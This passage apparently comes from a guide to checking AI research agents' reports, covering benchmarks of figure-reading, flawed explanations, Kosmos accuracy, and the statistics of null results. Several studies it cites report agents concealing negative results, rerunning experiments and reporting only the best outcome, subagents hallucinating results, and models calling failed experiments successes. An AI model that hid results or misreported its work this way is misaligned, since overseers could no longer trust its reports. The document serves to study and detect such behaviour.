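When the information is visible, models' mistakes usually come from misreading it and rarely from inventing things. For *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) worked with 31 life scientists to write 161 questions about laboratory images, such as gels, cell counts and plasmid maps (diagrams of small rings of DNA). The best two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered only 26.5% correctly without tools. A language model then sorted the failures of ten models by their main cause.

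| Type of failure | Share of each model's failures |
|---|---|
| Miscounting or mismeasuring | 28–42% |
| Reading the wrong value, label or feature | 13–26% |
| Misunderstanding how the plot or diagram works | 14–22% |
| Overlooking visible evidence | 12–21% |
| Wrong arithmetic or units after a correct reading | 4–11% |
| Applying a wrong scientific rule | 2–6% |
| Inventing a finding | 0–4% |

In one failure, GLM-4.6V had to identify which features on a plasmid map were at least 600 units long. It answered from the typical length of such features instead of measuring them on the map. An agent that reads its own results this way reports what it already believed instead of what the experiment showed.

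The models' stated confidence was little help in finding the errors. At most 30% of the answers that a model rated as high-confidence were correct.

When Lau and colleagues let the models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 26.5% to 49.1%, while GLM-4.6V's fell slightly. Research agents usually have such tools, so the scores without them probably understate what agents can do. But the models used 10 to 432 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for) when they had the tools, so an agent may not use them on every plot.

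Calibration plots are closer to an agent's daily work, because someone has to look at each one and decide whether the experiment succeeded. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 sets of such plots, mostly from tuning quantum computers. About three quarters of the data was simulated. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 72.3 out of 100 across six kinds of question.

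The models were much better at describing the plots than at judging them. They scored 65 to 91 on description, but only 32 to 67 on deciding whether the experiment had gone as expected. They also tended to mistake failures for successes. In 60.7% of the cases where the experiment had used poor settings, the models said that it had behaved as expected. When they had to give a specific diagnosis, 85% of their errors were failed experiments that they called successes. Trehan and Chopra saw the same bias in agents reading reports, so switching from summaries to plots does not remove it.

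Labelled example plots helped the stronger models diagnose failed experiments. When Cao and colleagues showed the models one plot for each possible outcome, Claude Opus 4.6's diagnosis score rose from 60.5 to 89.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.2 to 89.8. Many open-weight models got worse, apparently because they could not relate several example images to a new one. Adding a few plots of known failures to the prompt is therefore an easy way to help a strong model.

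A correct conclusion can also rest on a misread figure. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPanel*, asked 15 models about figures with several panels and audited their explanations for 251 questions. Depending on the model, between 8% and 57% of the correct answers had explanations with a clear factual error about the figure. The questions were multiple-choice, which makes it easier to choose the correct answer despite misreading the figure.

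The audit separated errors in reading a value from errors in choosing where to look. In one case, a model was asked about mice but read the data for humans, and read it correctly. A sharper image won't necessarily fix this visual form of misattribution. When the researchers told one model which object and condition to look for, without revealing the value, it found the right observation in 42 of 57 cases, up from 29. Giving it enlarged sections of the figure instead raised the number only to 30.

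### Values from the file, shape from the plot

An agent seldom needs to read values from a plot of its own results, because the data file contains the exact numbers and a short script can retrieve them and calculate any differences. A reader can check a claim such as "the new method wins on all four datasets" in the same way.

A plot is better for questions about shape, such as whether training had levelled off when the agent stopped it, whether the average depends on one outlier, or whether the fit misses the data systematically. If the agent describes a shape, the reader should replot the data, because the agent chose the axes and smoothing in its own figure.

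The file and the plot may not show whether a higher value is better. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for error. Higher is also better for log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, but many programs report it with the sign reversed, so that lower is better. In cmbagent, the judge model is prompted to consider whether higher or lower values are better, so it makes that choice after the results are in.

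It is safer to write the direction into the experiment's settings before the first run and let the code calculate the improvement:

improvement = d × (new score − old score) / |old score|

Here d is +1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better. For the AI Scientist's moons data, where lower was better and the score went from 0.090 to 0.093, the formula gives −1 × 0.003 / 0.090, or −3.3%. The minus sign shows that the score got worse before the agent describes the change. Some measures have a target instead of a direction. Reduced chi-squared, which compares a model's misfit with the expected noise, should be close to 1, so the settings should include the target and the code should calculate how far the result is from it.

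## Testing whether the explanation fits the agent's own data

After confirming that a score really improved, a reader still needs to check the agent's explanation of the improvement. A report can describe a result correctly but give the wrong reason for it, and a report that gets both right in one setting may get them wrong in another. The gain from the AI Scientist's "style adapter", for example, may have been real but due only to the bigger network. The reason matters because people use it to predict where else the result will hold.

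### Telling muons from electrons

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested agents' explanations on a particle physics problem involving a simulated light sensor in glacial ice. When a charged particle moves through the ice faster than light does, it gives off a faint glow called Cherenkov light, and the sensor records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether these arrival times can be used to tell muons from electrons.

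A muon travels a long way in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its track sends light directly to the sensor. That light arrives first, within a few nanoseconds. A few photons arrive later, some scattered by the ice and some from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron instead sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

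One measure that captures this difference is the early fraction:

early fraction = photons that arrive less than W after the first one / all photons in the event

With W at about 1 nanosecond, the early fraction is roughly twice as high for muons as for electrons when the particle passes 10 or 20 m from the sensor. At 25 m, the sensor detects only about four photons per event, which is too few for a run of 50 events to show a reliable difference.

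The obvious alternative, the spread (standard deviation) of the arrival times within an event, is less consistent. At 10 m the two particles have nearly the same spread, but at 20 and 25 m the muons' spread is about 2 to 4 nanoseconds wider.

### Four prompts and 28 episodes

Eulig ran the task 20 times with Claude Opus 4.6, five times for each of four prompts. Eulig then ran each prompt once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding eight episodes.

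Eulig labelled an episode "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" if it met two conditions. First, the agent's method had to reproduce the claimed result on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent had offered as evidence. Second, the agent had to either defend the result with physics that its data contradicted or extend the result to conditions its evidence did not cover.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Right result, wrong reason: Claude | Right result, wrong reason: Gemini |
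|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question, the simulator and a free choice of distances from 10 to 25 m | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step procedure | The question, fixed distances of 10, 20 and 25 m, and an instruction to challenge its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Answer supplied | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Planted claim | Two candidate measures and a background text with a false claim about one of them | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
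| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

None of the five Claude agents gave a wrong physical reason under the five-step procedure, but this is less encouraging because four of them gave no physical reason for their final choice. When they had to challenge their conclusions, those four switched from timing to counting photons or to a statistical classifier. All four had computed an early fraction, but with windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which blur the difference. Both Gemini models kept to timing under the same procedure, and both gave wrong reasons.

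When the prompt supplied the formula, all five Claude agents applied it correctly and warned that it becomes unreliable at 25 m. None of the five agents with the open-ended prompt found the formula. In the 15 Claude episodes where the prompt did not give the answer, three agents chose a timing measure that stayed reliable across distances. All three had the prompt that named two candidates.

### The same mistake three times

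Three of the open-ended agents independently made the same mistake. They realised that early light matters but measured it as the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. By this measure, electrons had more early light at 10 m, which the agents attributed to a compact shower giving a sharper leading edge. When early light is measured in a fixed 1-nanosecond window, electrons have less of it.

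| Share of early photons | Muons, 10 m | Electrons, 10 m | Muons, 25 m | Electrons, 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20–25% of the event's time range (the three agents' events) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond (events from episode 19) | 0.365 | 0.170 | 0.363 | 0.338 |

The first row mostly reflects how many photons an event contains. At close range, an electron event has a median of 114 photons and a muon event only 14. With 114 photons, a few usually arrive very late and stretch the time range. Suppose 100 photons arrive within 15 nanoseconds and one more arrives at 80 nanoseconds. The first quarter of the range is then 20 nanoseconds long and contains every photon but one, whatever the leading edge looks like. At 25 m, both particles produce about four photons, and the difference disappears. In a larger sample pooled from other episodes, it reverses, with 0.53 for muons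 and 0.48 for electrons.

The three agents saw the signal fade with distance and limited their claims accordingly, but their explanation was false even at 10 m. None of them tried a fixed window, which gives 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons on their own events at 10 m.

### Episode 19

The prompt with the planted claim tested whether agents would follow the evidence when it contradicted their instructions. Its background text included a partly correct claim, that muons' arrival times should spread more widely, and a false one, that electrons should have more early light because their shower is compact. The agent had to compute both measures, choose the better one and explain why it works.

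All five Claude agents rejected the false claim. In episode 19, the agent found higher early fractions for muons at all three distances (0.365 against 0.200 at 20 m, along with the values in the table above) and stated that the data contradicted the background text. It then recommended the spread as the better measure and defended it with three statements that its own tables refute:

- It claimed that the geometry of the muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. At 10 m, where this account predicts the clearest difference, its table had 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.
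- It dismissed the early fraction because the direction of the difference was supposedly unstable. In its table for the 1-nanosecond window, muons were ahead every time.
- It presented the spread as a measure for all distances, although it separated the particles only at 20 and 25 m.

The recommendation was more defensible than the reasons given for it. When Eulig compared single runs from many episodes, the early fraction wrongly put electrons ahead in 11 of 26 runs at 25 m, while the spread did so in 5 of 26. At 10 m the early fraction never did so, but the spread did in 10 of 25 runs. A correct report would have recommended the spread at 25 m and the early fraction at 10 m.

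Eulig also tested the geometric explanation by removing the latest 5% of photons from each event. If the length of the track determined the spread, this should hardly change it. But the muons' spread at 10 m fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so most of it comes from the late photons. The simulator labels the origin of every photon, and 20–30% of the light in muon events comes from secondary electrons. Sixteen of the 20 Claude reports did not mention this source.

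### Three Gemini cases or four

*Position* counts three cases among the eight Gemini episodes in its full text, but the abstract on its conference page gives four. The difference is probably an open-ended episode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the spread separated the particles almost completely at 10 m. When Eulig recalculated the result from that agent's data, the spread ranked a random muon above a random electron only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The full paper classes the episode as a plain failure because both its answer and its reason were wrong. The abstract also describes an earlier form of the proposed test, so it probably predates this way of classifying episodes. Three is the right count under the published definition, though four of the eight agents gave a reason that their data did not support.

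Two of the three remaining cases, both under the five-step procedure, show that a plausible explanation can conflict with the agent's own data. Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electrons should have the wider spread at every distance because an electron's shower smears out its light, but it found wider spreads for muons at 20 and 25 m. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued from the angle of Cherenkov light that muons should have the wider spread, but it found a wider spread for electrons at 10 m (5.98 nanoseconds against 4.27). As a result, its rule for picking out muons mainly picked out electrons at that distance.

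### Two checks that need no second opinion

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, which tests the agent's explanation under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it:

1. Find the agent's stated reason for the result.
2. Turn it into a prediction with a direction, such as "muons have the wider spread at 10 m".
3. Look up the result at that setting in the agent's files, or run one more simulation.
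4. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the explanation before anyone relies on it.

This check caught episode 19 and the three Gemini cases, where the contradicting number was already in the agent's own data. It did not catch the three agents with the stretched window, because they had limited their claims to the distances where their measure worked. For those agents, Eulig used a recomputation check, which calculates an established measure on the same data. With the fixed window, muons came out ahead, contrary to the agents' explanation. Recomputation works only when someone already knows the right measure, so it suits replications and benchmarks better than new problems.

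Together the checks caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so seven out of seven is not a detection rate. An explanation can also pass the checks at every tested setting and still be wrong.

A failed prediction can also be a false alarm. In the remaining Gemini case, Flash claimed that muons have the wider spread, but its run at 25 m showed the reverse (8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons). Flash noticed this, blamed scattering without testing that idea, and still called the measure robust. It was wrong to dismiss the result, but when many runs are pooled, muons do have the wider spread at 25 m, so the reversal was noise. A reader who finds a failed prediction should repeat the run with more events before rejecting the explanation.

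The counts show that the failure happens, but not how often. They come from one simulated task, with five episodes per prompt for Claude and one for each Gemini model, and all three models are well behind current ones. The Gemini agents also used different scaffolding. Eulig classified every episode without a second rater, although others can recompute the measures from the published simulation data.

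Relying on one person to judge explanations is a weakness. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded claims by an agent that measures quantum devices. They gave the same score to only 45% of the 53 claims they both scored. Their notes suggest they disagreed because one lowered the grade for poor data before judging the reasoning, while the other graded the reasoning itself and noted the caveat the agent should have added. Grading the result and the reasoning separately would remove that source of disagreement.

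### Accuracy from measurement to interpretation

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, provides evidence from biology. It spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing a dataset and searching the literature, then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the cited code or papers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

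| Type of statement | What the scientists judged | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Whether their own analysis of the data reproduced it | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Whether published research supported it | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Whether it was a reasonable inference, assuming the results were correct | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Accuracy was clearly lower for interpretation. A gap as large as that between data analysis and synthesis would arise by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test), but the test treats the statements as independent, and they came from only three reports. With 19 synthesis statements, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 34% to 80%. The first two types score almost the same, and the scientists judged each type by a different standard, so the figures don't show a steady decline as interpretation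 increases.

The scientists assumed that the underlying results were correct when they scored synthesis, so even the low score of 57.9% does not include errors carried over from the analysis. If the two kinds of error were independent, an interpretation based on one analysis would have both a correct result and a sound inference only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. That may be part of the reason, but the scientists had to judge whether the inference was reasonable, not whether it was valuable. Two of the published judgments, both about chilled mouse brains, point to a simpler problem, which is that Kosmos can build an explanation on a small difference without evidence that the difference matters. In one, Kosmos attributed a chemical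 change to temperature rather than to the researchers' activation of certain brain cells. The scientist accepted this because the experiment's design supported it, since two groups of mice had the same activation and differed only in temperature. In the other, a certain class of membrane fats made up 31.0% of the total in cold mice and 30.0% in warm ones, and Kosmos presented this as a mechanism that could protect the cells. The scientist rejected the claim because the untreated mice fell in between and there was no evidence that such a small change has any effect.

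Sometimes the dataset cannot show whether the explanation is correct. Kosmos also concluded that the cold brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the data contained only the amounts present at one moment, and distinguishing the two processes requires measuring how fast each one runs. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that more analysis cannot replace an experiment that discriminates between the possible explanations. For the style adapter, that experiment would compare it with an ordinary network of the same size.

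An explanation that names particular causes should also do better than causes chosen at random. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, applied this test to three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation:

- Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. In the four cell lines with complete data, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40), and 76% of random five-gene sets had one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but four cell lines cannot settle it, because even a perfect ranking in either direction would occur by chance one time in twelve.
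- Kosmos picked out two genes as predictors of the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.4% of random genes matched. This is the best-supported claim of the three, but if Kosmos searched thousands of genes to find CDO1, some gene was bound to rank that high.
- A set of 12 genes predicted the return of prostate cancer better than about 98% of random sets by one measure. By another, 37% of random sets had an effect at least as large.

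Agents can also describe a pattern without finding the explanation. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of agents the questions from published papers, withheld the findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered. One paper was about a neural network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The agents recovered 76% of its findings on average. They were better at showing that the network's internal activity contains information about future moves than at altering that activity to change the network's plans, which is the stronger test of whether the network uses the information. They also missed the finding that the network plans both forwards and backwards.

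### Can newer models narrow their own claims?

GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, often limits claims without being told which ones go too far. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise paragraphs from computer science papers that people wrote before ChatGPT's release. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the original claims, while every other model retracted 1% or less.

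Two doctoral students checked a sample of claims and the model's revisions against the full papers. For these revisions, the model had to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students agreed that 28 of its 48 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and they disagreed or were unsure about the rest. All 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or false were warranted. This is evidence that a current model can recognise overclaiming in other people's work. Agents may do worse when explaining their own experiments, which Liao and colleagues did not test.

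When the prompt asked only for polishing, GPT-6 Astra added no more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had. When the prompt asked the models to check the claims, they added many, and the students judged 36 of 60 sampled qualifications from three models to be redundant. A cautious tone is therefore weak evidence that an agent tested the limits of its claim. Readers can compare a specific qualification such as "at 20 and 25 m, with 50 events per run" with the list of runs, but they can't check a vague one such as "in the evaluated settings".

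## Judging how null and negative results were handled

A negative result goes against the agent's hypothesis, often by showing no detectable effect (a null result). It can save other researchers from repeating a failed idea, but only if the report describes it correctly.

Suppose again that an agent tests a new training schedule for an image classifier and finds no gain. It might hide the result, or explain it away, for example by blaming a short training run without trying a longer one. Either way, the agent keeps its hypothesis despite the evidence. Or it might report the result openly but conclude that the schedule does not work, when the test was too small to detect a realistic gain. The agent then gives up an idea that may be right, and readers can easily miss the error because a report of failure sounds modest.

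Some agents hide results. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues caught two older systems running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1% of 800 agent trajectories. But a close study of agents on two hard research questions found a different problem.

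### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answers on the web or remember them from training. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

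One question was about the "personas" of language models, their stable patterns of behavior. The agent had to find out whether it could split a persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops that works without the correct answers and exploits something specific to this kind of model.

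Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for GPUs, and six days, including a one-day extension. The agents could send drafts to a reviewer agent that saw only the finished PDF. Apart from extending the deadline, the researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable final version.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
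|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Model credits used | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a few minor findings that interested the graders. The graders gave low scores mainly for the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing.

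### No hidden experiments

Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before the runs. Of the eleven who answered the relevant part, seven expected an agent to cherry-pick its results or analyses, and four expected it to misreport an experiment.

The researchers went through the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment to make a final paper's conclusion more compelling. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. They also supplied a script that reproduces every result in the paper.

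The Personas agent had planned to claim that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but it dropped the claim when an early test found no such transfer. Later it compared its method with a rival technique on the same training budget, and the result overturned the main claim of its draft. It used part of the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method and recorded that the method failed decisively. The agent had several chances to leave these results out to make the paper more attractive.

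In the logs, the researchers also found five cases in which a subagent hallucinated or misrepresented the results of work the main agent had delegated to it. The main agents caught all five before the final drafts. They had been explicitly instructed to double-check the subagents' work, and the honesty of the papers depended partly on that instruction. Readers of another agent's report should find out whether its scaffold included a similar check.

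Some of the collaborators viewed the negative papers less favourably, arguing that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended work. Kirgis and colleagues reserve that term for deceiving the reviewer with a marketable but unsupported result, and these agents did not do that. But the agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report that they had failed, so a broad negative claim was one way to finish the task.

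### Ambitious ideas dropped on thin evidence

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left before the original deadline. It then changed its goal from building the alarm to arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage over methods that work with any model.

The paper wrongly concluded from a few failed signals that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He praised the paper for documenting its limitations and added that, in his experience, these particular signals do not work. The individual null results may therefore be correct.

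The same paper contained a negative claim that needs much less evidence. An alarm that uses only the inputs cannot detect a change in the link between inputs and correct answers if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. This follows from the definition of the problem, so the agent doesn't need to test many detectors to support it. The claim that no internal signal beats an outside method does not follow from a definition, and its strength depends on how many signals the agent tested and how well.

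The tests were not very realistic. The agent mostly took real tables and shifted the data artificially, using naturally shifted data only in a final set of experiments. Its own fallback detector scored 0.76 on the artificial shifts and 0.60 on the real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Success on artificial shifts was therefore a poor guide to performance on real ones, so a method that failed on artificial shifts might still work on real ones.

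The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas so quickly that they ended up with the least interesting ones.

One of the Personas agent's null results has several possible explanations. Earlier research had found "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The agent trained models on the style of such answers alone and found that the bad behaviour did not spread. David Africa, who graded the paper, thought this could be significant because it was unexpected. But Africa suspected that the small, hand-written training sets were largely responsible, since emergent misalignment is hard to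 produce even in good conditions.

To help separate these explanations, the agent could run a positive control by training a model on data already known to cause the effect, with the same code and measurements. If the bad behaviour spread in that model but not in the one trained on style alone, the null result would be informative. If it spread in neither model, the experiment could not have detected the effect. Repeating the test on more models, as this agent did with some of its negative findings, does not help if the training data are too weak to cause the effect in any of them.

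The reviewer agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It told the TabPFN agent that "a null over six hand-designed statistics" does not establish that there is no advantage, which is essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents responded to such criticism mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. This was better than overclaiming, but it left the tests as weak as before, and both agents had more than half of their credits left to run stronger ones.

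To find out whether the model or the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent was also honest. It registered its hypotheses, tested its ideas on a dataset with a real shift, and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. But it spent most of its time moving from one hypothesis to the next, and began scaling one up only when most of its $3,000 was gone. The money ran out after just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. Its experiments were again too small, and its reviewer again recommended rejection.

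Three runs on two questions are too few to show how often agents hide results or give up too early. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that its well-known position in the debate on whether AI will soon improve itself could influence the research. Such a bias might affect how the team describes the failures, but it is unlikely to make the team overlook misconduct by agents.

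The collaborators also disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents could not move past their first conclusions or make use of criticism. The two explanations call for different remedies, but the logs do not show which is right.

### What a small test can rule out

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a new method really does raise accuracy from 70% to 72%. The agent tests the old method on 200 items and the new one on another 200, and counts a difference as real if it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The random variation in the measured difference (its standard error) is:

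√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 200) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

The standard error of the measured difference is about 4.5 points, more than twice the true gain of 2 points. To be significant, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 8.9 points, in either direction. That happens only about 7% of the time, including nearly 1% in which the new method appears significantly worse. A method with no effect would produce a significant difference 5% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes a 2-point gain from no gain.

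The conventional target is 80% power. The number of items it requires in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,100

The last column of the table shows how much a null result should change the mind of a reader who initially thought a 2-point gain and no gain were equally likely.

| Items per arm | Smallest significant difference | Chance of detecting the gain | Belief in the gain after a null result (50% before) |
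|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 7% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points | 17% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 2.8 points | 29% | 43% |
| 4,000 | 2.0 points | 50% | 34% |
| 8,100 | 1.4 points | 80% | 17% |

A null result with 200 items per arm should barely change the reader's belief about whether a method works. An agent that drops the method after such a result has revised its belief far more than the evidence justifies. Repeating this mistake can lead an agent to discard several methods that work. If it tested six methods with this sample size, and each improved accuracy by 2 points, it would find no significant difference for any of them about 64% of the time.

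Many machine-learning experiments are more sensitive than this because both methods answer the same questions, which removes the variation in difficulty between separate question sets. If only the new method is right on 6% of the questions and only the old one on 4%, about 2,000 shared questions give an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gain. With 200 shared questions, the chance is only about 15%.

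Adding test questions does not help if the variation comes mainly from training. A network trained twice with different random seeds can score differently on the same test, so the agent has to repeat the training to measure this variation. One AI reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues criticized the results for depending on "n=1 cells", meaning conditions with a single observation.

An experiment can provide good evidence that an effect is absent, or at least too small to matter. The agent first has to name the smallest effect that would matter, and then show that the confidence interval excludes it. If two methods each score 70% on separate sets of 200 items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +9 points. The agent can conclude that any gain is probably below 9 points, but not that there is none. If there is no real difference, the agent needs about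 11,000 items per method for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 2 points in either direction.

### Null results from 936 agents

A much larger study, published in November 2026, also found that agents reported failures openly but overstated what those failures proved. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints, led the project. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results in detail. People supplied the computers, budgets and broad topics, and the agents chose their hypotheses and designs. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models.

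Only 22.6% of the studies reported evidence supporting their main hypothesis. Once negative results received the same credit as positive ones, the agents cited both equally often. Agents that underreport failures may therefore be responding partly to what their scaffold or prompt rewards, as the AI Scientist did when its prompt always required ablation tables.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours. One correction, quoted in Times Higher Education, began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Another agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment behind its submission to a journal the agents had founded, and it withdrew the paper. It had checked its work after the journal's editor, also an agent, warned of similar faults in other papers. Without the leak, accuracy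 fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

These corrections are good evidence that agents can publicly withdraw a favourable result, but they do not show how many wrong claims remained. The agents also worked in a community where others read and checked their posts, and an agent working alone may be less careful.

The team also compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the texts without author names and scored them on several criteria, including claim calibration (how well the claims match the evidence). The agents' papers scored 2.08 points higher on claim calibration, on a 10-point scale.

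That result is weaker than it looks because, according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints, but this null result does not show that they were equally good. The judges also read only the manuscripts, and all 21 other text-only judge setups the team tried failed a simple check with scrambled text.

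The agents' handling of null results is another reason to doubt the high calibration scores. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. A reader who sees only the manuscript can easily miss this error, because "we found no significant difference" and "there is no difference" seem to mean the same thing. Detecting it requires the sample size and the confidence interval, and sometimes the data.

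People make this mistake just as often. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals, all of which mentioned a non-significant finding in their discussion sections. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles interpreted the finding as the absence of an effect, and only 4% to 8% explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. They cite an earlier study that found the error in 72% of the abstracts it examined.

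The agents' 68% is close to that 72%, although the fields differ and the two teams may have applied different standards. Murphy and colleagues also counted softer statements, such as that two groups were "similar", which partly explains their higher figure. Agents therefore seem about as careful with null results as human researchers are.

Some negative findings came from broken experiments. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests to a model, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The measured drop was real, but it was caused by the connection to the model, not the method under test. Repeating the experiment under the same limits would have produced the same false finding, probably with a low p-value.

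Reviewers could not reliably tell from the text which papers had such problems. The journal's text-only referees, which were also agents, found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. A guest editor later turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The results overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The label "major" was therefore informative, but a reader needed to run the code to find out which objections changed the conclusion.

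### What to ask of a reported null

Most of these questions take a few minutes if the artifacts are available:

1. Could the experiment have detected the effect? Look for errors in the raw log, and for a positive control in which the same set-up detects an effect that is known to exist. If there is neither a clean log nor a control, the null result may only describe a fault.
2. What is the smallest effect that would matter? The agent should have written this down before seeing the result. None of the 599 psychology articles did so, so a reader will often have to choose a value.
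3. Which effects do the data leave open? If the report gives no confidence interval, calculate one from the result files. When the interval still includes an effect worth having, the correct conclusion is that the test was inconclusive.
4. How far does the negative claim reach? "These six signals failed on artificially shifted data" describes an experiment. "No internal signal can help" needs either an argument that covers every signal or a much broader search.
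5. Did the agent test its excuse? "The training run was too short" is a new hypothesis, and the trajectory should contain a longer run. One of the Gemini agents in Eulig's particle experiment blamed scattering for a contrary result and never tested the idea.
6. Did the agent examine welcome and unwelcome results equally? When a replication briefly seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It was right to check, but an agent that looks for errors only in results it dislikes will tend to keep its first conclusion.
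7. What did the agent do with the rest of its budget? If it had money and time for a larger test but added a caveat instead, its decision to stop says little about the idea.

These questions cannot uncover a null result that the agent left out, so it helps to compare the report with the original plan here too. If the plan lists three methods and the report discusses one, the trajectory shows whether the other two failed or, as in the Personas project, never ran.

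## Counting the runs and analyses behind a reported gain

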